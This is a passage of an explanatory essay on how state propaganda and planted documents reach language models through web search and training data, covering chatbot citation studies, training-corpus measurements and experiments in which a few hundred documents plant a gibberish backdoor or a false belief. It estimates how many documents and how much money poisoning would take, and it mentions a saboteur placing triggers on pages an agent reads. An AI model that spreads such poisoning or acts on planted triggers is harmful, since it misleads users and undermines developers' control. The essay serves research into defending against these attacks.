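Russian answers cited such sources more often than Latvian ones on 52 of the 54 questions. The researchers found the same pattern in 13,476 answers about Sweden's 2026 election, where hostile-state sources appeared in 20.9% of the Russian answers and 0.1% of the Swedish ones. The rate was also below 1% in Arabic and Somali, so the problem isn't common to all minority languages.

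Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to retrieval. Citations did not become more frequent as the election approached, which counts against a coordinated campaign. In Russian, Gemini cited hostile-state sources in 57.5% of its answers, Claude in 41.4%, Google's AI Overviews in 20% and OpenAI's service in 16.8%. Gemini and AI Overviews are both Google products, yet their rates differ almost threefold, which suggests that the design of the search system matters a great deal. Shortly before the election, Claude almost completely stopped citing the Russian state outlets Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti. A change to its search or filters would explain this more easily than a change in what the model had learned.

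The results don't fit the data void explanation neatly, because hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. They appeared in up to 80% of answers about whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers. Reliable material on Latvian language policy is plentiful, but much less of it may be in Russian, and an assistant that searches in the user's language may miss the rest. The most-cited source was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet operating in Latvia that the researchers judge to follow Kremlin narratives.

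The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile citations. Most of the others led to institutions that operate openly, such as Sputnik and Russia's foreign ministry. ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation, had also found that open state sources were common in its 2025 test of four chatbots in five languages. Almost a fifth of the answers about the war in Ukraine cited Russian state-attributed sources, and answers to questions with a pro-Russian slant cited them more often.

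An answer can cite a state source and still be accurate. Most of the answers that the NATO researchers could check were accurate, and in one case Claude cited Russia's election commission for uncontroversial facts about how Latvians vote. The greater concern is that users can't tell when a source is state media. Only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most frequently used state media identified them as such.

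However, a model can name an outlet that it learned about in training or one that it has just looked up, and the name alone doesn't show which. For example, Euronews (2026) reports that Mistral Small 3.2 supported a recurring pro-Kremlin claim about Volodymyr Zelenskyy and cited an investigation by r-FBI, an outlet under EU sanctions.

### Propaganda in the training data

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched Common Crawl to find out whether such material has also reached training data. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

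About one crawled document in 80 reached Olmo 3's final pretraining mix. At that rate, about 500 of the 40,000 Pravda pages would end up in a model's training data. That is more than the 250 documents that created a backdoor that triggers gibberish, in an experiment DFRLab cites as a reason for alarm. But those 250 documents all taught the model the same response, while the Pravda pages cover hundreds of subjects, and only a few of them may support any one claim.

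DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned from Pravda. The training data for the largest suitable base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, ends in December 2023, before most of the network's pages existed. DFRLab tested the model on older propaganda instead. When DFRLab gave it the opening of a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model also reproduced a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster.

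Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from a propaganda site run by Doppelgänger, a long-standing Russian operation, but the model couldn't reproduce any of the text that DFRLab tried. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, which would be a case of low inclusion probability, or the model may have trained on them without memorizing them.

Even the RT result shows only that a base model trained on the articles it can recite. An assistant built on that model won't necessarily endorse their claims. DFRLab expects the Pravda pages to skew future models, but its tests didn't measure whether they do.

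Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) present much stronger evidence in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a *Nature* paper that combines six studies, mostly about China. They first searched CulturaX, an open training corpus, for documents that shared five-word sequences with news the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the number that matched Chinese Wikipedia.

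Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched state-coordinated news. If a claim's influence depends on its share of the text on that subject, as the formula n/(n+c) suggests, then 24% is the relevant figure and the overall 1.64% understates the effect. A government that orders newspapers to print its own account and forbids criticism both raises n and lowers c.

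Much of the matching text appeared outside official sites. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same wording spreads through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like ordinary web text. A filter that removes only state outlets would miss those copies.

Waight and colleagues then checked whether commercial models had trained on this material. They gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3% to 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases from general Chinese web text. Newer models completed considerably more.

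To test cause and effect, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter open model, on state-coordinated articles. After training on 6,400 articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. If the training had no effect, the figure would have been about 50%. Training on other Chinese text shifted the answers less. In an example from *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' summary of their work in Good Authority, both models were asked whether China is an autocracy. The original answered that it is, and the retrained model answered that China is a democracy.

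The 6,400 articles fall within the range of 2,000 to 10,000 documents in which Slocum and colleagues saw plausible false beliefs emerge. In both experiments the documents came at the end of training, so Waight and colleagues advise caution. But a state isn't limited to 6,400 articles, since millions are already online.

The researchers compared commercial models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine human raters, who didn't know which language an answer had come from, judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, answers in the national language favored the government more where the press was less free. A rerun with newer models, including GPT-5.5, gave a similar pattern.

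The comparison between countries is only a correlation. Developers may post-train their models differently in different languages, and ordinary people in an unfree country may write more favorably about their government, sincerely or out of caution. Waight and colleagues say the case for training as the cause rests on how the six investigations fit together. They found no evidence that any government set out to influence language models. State media may have shaped the models simply by publishing for human readers.

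State media from countries other than China also appears in training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state media articles, in 114 languages, in the FineWeb training corpora. The count includes state-controlled public broadcasters as well as propaganda outlets, and it doesn't measure what models learn from the articles.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered its training data specifically for Russian state propaganda, which they believe nobody had done before. They argue that Russian law suppresses dissenting views on subjects such as gay rights, so Russian-language web text on these subjects mostly reflects the state's position, even when private individuals wrote it. Filtering can remove some of that text but can't supply the views that people were afraid to publish.

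A model's answers from training may also differ sharply from those it gives when using web search. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports on a benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language, which put 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives to 60 models in three languages. According to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), the models could not search the web. Anthropic's Claude models did best, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. A Claude model also graded the answers, which may have biased the results toward Claude models, although experts from Propastop had checked its grading. Yet with search switched on, Claude cited hostile-state sources in 41.4% of its Russian-language answers about the Latvian election, more than twice the rate of OpenAI's service.

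## What a lone writer, an advocate or a propagandist can achieve

Some governments have filled the web with millions of articles, but most people who would like to influence a model can write a few hundred texts at best. What they get for the effort is their *leverage*, the change in a model's behavior per document written. Suppose a text ends up on k web pages, and each page has a probability p of reaching the training set. The text then adds k · p planted documents on average. If each planted document shifts the base model's behavior by an amount e, and a fraction s of that shift survives post-training, then

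leverage ≈ k · p · e · s

Waight and colleagues trained a model on 6,400 state-coordinated articles, after which it gave more pro-government answers at a rate nearly 30 percentage points above chance, or about half a point per hundred articles. On average, only one in 80 documents crawled for Olmo 3 reached its training set. At that rate, the same shift would have taken about 512,000 articles.

The formula is only a rough guide because e depends on how many planted documents the model has already trained on. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 100 planted documents had no clear effect, but 250 created a strong backdoor.

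### Four aims

A writer's leverage also depends on what they want to change. The table gives the most useful document count for each of four aims. These counts apply only if the documents are already in the training data.

| Aim | Best available count | Stage at which researchers measured it | Shown in a released model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach a behavior to a rare phrase | 250 documents, for gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining from scratch, up to 13 billion parameters | Not with an outsider's documents |
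| Establish a new name or fact | About 300 exposures for an invented fact; 2,000 to 10,000 documents for a plausible false one (Slocum and colleagues) | Pretraining of 360-million-parameter models; further training of a finished 70-billion-parameter assistant | Chatbots have repeated invented names, but probably looked them up |
| Change the answer to a contested question | 6,400 articles (Waight and colleagues) | Continued pretraining of a 13-billion-parameter model | Indirect evidence, for state media with millions of articles |
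| Change a general disposition | 500 million tokens, or roughly 680,000 documents (Tice and colleagues) | Midtraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, with part of the effect left after post-training | Only by a developer: Anthropic trains Claude on such documents |

Smaller amounts have shifted a disposition, though less durably. The triggers in the Gaperon models don't count for the first aim, because the developers planted them in their own data.

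### A lone writer

A blogger with 200 essays of about 1,500 tokens each would have published 300,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 gibberish documents. At the average odds of one in 80, only two or three of the essays would reach a training set. On a site that crawlers visit often and filters rate highly, the number might be 100 or more, but nobody has published inclusion rates for individual blogs.

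The blogger's best chance is with a new name or idea, because a coined term has no competing text and other people may adopt it. The software engineer Goedecke, in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, notes that models train on far more discussion of a popular post than on the post itself. His example is "glue work", a name for under-rewarded coordination work that a talk by Tanya Reilly made popular. When someone asks GPT-5 about such work, it uses the term immediately. GPT-5 may have found the term through a web search, but the example shows how a lone writer could reach several hundred exposures without writing several hundred texts. Readers who repeat the idea raise k in the formula, and a filter for duplicates won't remove what they write because they use their own words.

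A distinctive style may also work a little like a harmless trigger. If certain phrases appear only in one person's essays, a model that has learned those essays will tend to continue the phrases in that person's style. In *You Should Write More Online*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern reports that models can identify his anonymous comments and imitate his style, and that a "Gwern" mentor character appears in current models when a conversation turns to the nature of language models. These are anecdotes from someone with an unusually large and widely read site, but they fit the experiments on triggers.

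The blogger can't achieve the other two aims through training. Even if all 200 essays reached the training set, they would have a weight of only 0.2% against 100,000 competing pages, by the formula n/(n+c). The essays' 300,000 tokens are 0.06% of the number Tice and colleagues added in midtraining to change a model's disposition. The blogger can still influence an answer through retrieval, where a single page may be enough.

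One objection, noted by Anthropic, is that an attacker who could guarantee one page's inclusion could make that page bigger. Nobody seems to have tested this. At Olmo 3's sequence length, a page of 420,000 tokens would make about 51 training sequences. These may not be equivalent to 250 documents if, as Souly and colleagues suspect, a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments.

### An advocate with allies

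An advocate who recruits 50 people to write 40 articles each has 2,000 distinct texts. That is the low end of the range in which Slocum and colleagues saw plausible beliefs emerge. But at average odds of inclusion, the group would have to publish 160,000 documents to get 2,000 into a training set.

Fewer documents may be enough if the subject is obscure. A campaign for an overlooked medical condition or a little-known historical claim may compete with only 100 other pages. If 300 of its articles entered the training data, they would make up 75% of the pages on the subject. That is also about as many exposures as models needed to learn invented facts. On abortion or immigration, the same 300 articles would make up almost none of the text.

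Allies help most by writing different texts, because a model applies a claim more widely after training on varied documents than on paraphrases. Slocum and colleagues also found that, for the same total number of tokens, varied documents worked better than expository text that stated the claim directly. Fifty people who each write about a view from their own experience supply this variety without trying, but it is mostly lost if they all post the same statement.

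Post-training can also undo an advocate's influence on a model. It removed most of the brand preference in the largest models that Graf and colleagues trained. Developers have an additional reason to correct bias on disputed political and religious questions, because a partisan chatbot would embarrass them.

At least one advocate has tried to change models' disposition by publishing fiction. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook proposed to offset the many stories in which AI betrays people. Silverbook guessed that training sets contain about a billion words of fiction about AI, 700 million from stories with a badly behaved AI and 300 million from stories with a good one. If those guesses are right, doubling the good stories would raise their share from 30% to 46%, and would cost about $7,000 at a few dollars per machine-written book of 100,000 words. Silverbook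 released 5,000 novels despite thinking that any safety strategy that depends on a nice internet was doomed.

A second collection, described in the project's progress report *Special Persona Training*, contained 40,000 stories about benevolent angelic beings. Researchers at Geodesic, the group behind Tice and colleagues' study, trained a model on the stories and told it that it was one of these beings. This had a mildly positive effect, but seemingly a smaller one than dense, repetitive text stating that the beings are always good. Silverbook became more pessimistic about using fiction to shape a model's character. The researchers put the stories directly into the training data, so the experiment didn't test the plan to flood the internet.

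A large group can also achieve little if its members post varied nonsense. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes protesters who hope to make models unreliable by feeding them bad information. If 46,000 people each wrote 100 posts of 100 tokens, and every post reached a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, the posts would make up about 0.008% of the text. General damage to a model depends on the share of planted text in its training data, so varied nonsense at that level would probably do little. The same people could do more if they all repeated one falsehood that no other page contradicted.

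### A propagandist with automation

A propagandist can publish far more text than a lone writer or an advocate, but much of it may be copies. Copying a text raises k, but it also lowers p because developers remove duplicates. Some copies probably remain in the training data, since Llama 3.1 could almost recite one Russian state article. But a model that can recite an article won't necessarily apply its claims elsewhere.

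Language models have also made it cheap to produce distinct texts. At the prices Slocum and colleagues paid, $16 to $80 for 20 million tokens, the 500 million tokens that changed a disposition in midtraining would cost $400 to $2,000. Producing 80 times as much text, to allow for what filters discard, would cost $32,000 to $160,000, which a state or a large company can easily afford. It is much harder to get that much new text crawled and selected, and to make its effect last through post-training, which the developer controls.

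A backdoor is probably the easiest of the four aims for someone with automation, because software can try to plant the hundreds of thousands of pages it might take. But a backdoor does little for persuasion, because ordinary users don't type the trigger. It is more useful to a saboteur, who could place the trigger on pages that an AI agent will read.

On contested questions, a government has an advantage over a private propagandist because it can silence the other side. This advantage is probably greatest in languages with little text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur text in the web data it examined, while a private campaign in English would need hundreds of millions of pages to reach a comparable share. Waight and colleagues conclude that governments and other powerful institutions now have more reason to control the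 media, because doing so may also shape language models.

Most propagandists can reach chatbot users without influencing a model's training. They can publish a new falsehood on a subject with few reliable pages and wait for chatbots to retrieve it, as supporters of the Kremlin have done repeatedly. The effect may be short-lived, but they don't have to guess about filters or training dates.

### Do attacks get easier as training sets grow?

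Souly and colleagues argue that an attacker's job gets easier as the training corpus grows. If 250 documents are enough at any scale, an attacker needs no more documents for a larger corpus but has more places to put them. A corpus of 5.5 trillion tokens has about 21 times as much text as the largest one in their experiment, so it offers about 21 times as many places if the extra text comes from similar pages. They add that larger models may also learn more from each planted document.

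The argument is sound if the number of documents needed stays constant beyond 13 billion parameters and the extra training text comes from pages that outsiders can alter, but both conditions are uncertain. Developers also enlarge their corpora with licensed books, repeated passes over good pages and machine-written text, which give outsiders few new ways to insert text. Machine rewriting of crawled pages removes nearly all gibberish backdoors. If developers crawl more but select more strictly, p falls, and the attacker may have to publish more than before.

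Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the experiment, thinks the finding is less useful to attackers than it appears, because attackers were already limited mainly by whether they could get documents into the training data. Someone who could place 250 documents could often have placed 2,500. Anthropic also thinks data poisoning somewhat favors the defender, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the developer can then inspect both the dataset and the finished model. This helps only if the developer knows what to look for, and existing tools for finding hidden triggers have limits.

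A stronger objection is that nobody has shown that a few hundred documents on the open web can change an answer from a released model that isn't searching the web. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate such an attack, since their models didn't go through realistic post-training. Later work has tested parts of this process separately. Graf and colleagues simulated documents passing through filters, and Hu, Hu and colleagues took agents through full post-training, where 250 short documents had no effect.

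How much this gap proves depends on whether the aim is to plant a backdoor or change a belief. Researchers avoid planting text on real websites because it could harm people, and a secret attacker wouldn't publish the results, so a released model could contain an undetected backdoor. A changed belief is harder to overlook because it affects answers to ordinary questions. Many people already post false claims in large numbers, so if a few hundred pages could regularly override what models have learned about well-known facts, users would probably have noticed by now.

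### Can 250 documents change what AI believes?

In the experiment, inserting 250 documents of about 1,680 tokens each into pretraining made base models of up to 13 billion parameters write gibberish after a rare phrase. This result does not show that 250 documents can change what AI believes.

A model with the gibberish backdoor has learned a response to a trigger, not a false belief about the world, and it answers normally when the trigger is absent. Implanting a plausible false claim usually took at least eight times as many documents as the backdoor. One method from Sutradhar and Roger used only 200 to 500 documents per claim, but it works only when the prompt states the claim. Even then, the model tended to give up the claim when a user pushed back over several turns.

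A published document also may not end up in the training set. Someone would have to try posting comments on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into it, and those comments would contain far less text than the backdoor documents did.

The effect must then survive post-training, which the models in the 250-document experiment never went through.

Finally, someone who shifts one model's behavior won't necessarily shift another's. Developers draw on some of the same web crawls, but they filter them differently and train at different times.

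If a few hundred documents about a subject nobody else discusses reach the training set, a base model may well learn their content. This matters to people who want future models to learn about them and their work.

### Writing for future models

The economist and blogger Tyler Cowen is the best-known advocate of writing for AI. In the Bloomberg column *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, Cowen (2025) says he uses language models at least ten times as often as Google and expects others to follow. Persuading the models even slightly would therefore increase a writer's influence on people. He suggests teaching them whatever they don't know, in text that is free to read. He also recommends being nice to them, because models trained on human writing may have learned to return favors, though he calls this conjecture.

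Cowen's other motive is a form of immortality. A model trained on most of what someone wrote could tell that person's grandchildren what their grandparent thought. For this reason he has blogged about his life between the ages of four and seven, according to a New Yorker article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025). He hopes the posts will help a future AI write a good biography of him, though human readers may not care about them.

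In August 2024, Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution quoted a more ambitious case from Gwern in *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?*. He argues that people who stop writing online are erasing their facts, values and goals from future models. He would pay to have his site in training sets, and he publishes his code with detailed explanations so that models will become more useful for his own purposes. He thinks early text may matter most, because later models will learn from earlier models' text. In an interview quoted in The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, he compares writing to voting on what AI becomes.

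The effects they hope for fall in different rows of the table. Almost nobody else writes about Cowen's childhood or Gwern's code, so a model could plausibly learn about either from one person's pages. Shifting a model's position on a disputed question takes thousands of documents, and giving it one's values may take far more.

Scott Alexander is skeptical of writing for AI in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*. He agrees that models can pass on what a writer knows, since GPT has referred him to his own blog posts, but he expects future models to review the evidence just as well without his help. On persuasion, he thinks developers' training will override the corpus on sensitive subjects such as religion. If it doesn't, he expects a model that averages the opinions in its training data to give one essay almost no weight, and a model that thinks for itself to eventually reason far beyond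 the essay. He thinks writing for AI would matter only for a model between these two, and he doesn't see what theory of AI motivation would predict one.

His dilemma is convincing for arguments but less so for facts. A capable model could find a good argument for atheism without help. But even a very intelligent model can't work out what happened to Cowen at the age of five, or what a naturalist counted in a particular pond last spring, unless someone recorded it.

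Goedecke accepts the argument for writing to reach people through both training and search. He thinks trying to shape a model's personality is pointless, because a few essays may have too little effect and, if the method did work, AI companies would take control of it. He also rejects Cowen's advice to be nice, comparing it to praising Google on a web page, which doesn't raise the page's ranking. No experiment seems to have tested flattery, but the closest evidence is against it. Slocum and colleagues found that changing the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in their documents made no measurable difference.

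Gwern's claim about early influence is the hardest to judge. If each generation of models multiplies some influence by r, then rᵐ of it remains after m generations. At r = 0.5, about 3% remains after five generations, while at any value above 1 the influence grows. Influence can pass between models because they learn from each other's writing. But each developer also selects that writing and trains on new data, and nobody has measured r for a lone writer's ideas. The alignment researcher Adam Scholl told The American Scholar that the human influence left in very capable systems might be "rather uninspiring".

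### Honest writers on thinly covered subjects

An honest specialist can influence a model on an obscure subject as much as a propagandist can. A nurse who documents a rare disease, or a speaker of a small language who writes about local history, may supply much of what a model learns about the subject. Accurate pages also protect against false ones, because a few hundred of them can match a small campaign on a subject that nobody else covers. If the model can search the web, even one good page can fill a data void as soon as the search engine finds it.

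This is a better argument for honest writing than Cowen's hope of persuading models on well-known controversies, though writing about a thinly covered subject doesn't guarantee influence on a model. In one experiment, small models learned almost nothing from new documents about entities that had rarely appeared in their earlier training data, so a specialist may need other people to write about the subject too.

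If a few hundred documents can settle what a model learns about an obscure product, a competitor can respond by publishing a few hundred more. Such a contest favors whoever writes most cheaply, usually someone using automation. Publicity firms already design press releases for chatbots, according to The American Scholar. Goedecke expects a struggle like the one between Google and the people who try to manipulate its rankings.

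Honest writers have one advantage over dishonest ones, because independent people who observe the same thing tend to report it consistently. A true claim can therefore gain supporting text that its first author didn't write, while a false claim has to spread from its source. Krestnikov's experiments with random errors suggest that people who get the subject wrong in unrelated ways don't reinforce each other.

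Developers and website owners will also respond, and some of their defenses will hurt honest writers. Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and asking platforms to require accounts or limit how fast people can comment. They found WordPress on 85.2% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could protect many of these pages at once. These defenses would do little harm to a specialist with a website, but more to people whose knowledge exists mainly in forum answers and comment threads. If developers went further and favored established sites, they would exclude many planted pages, but also the unknown specialist's blog, which may be the only accurate source on its subject.
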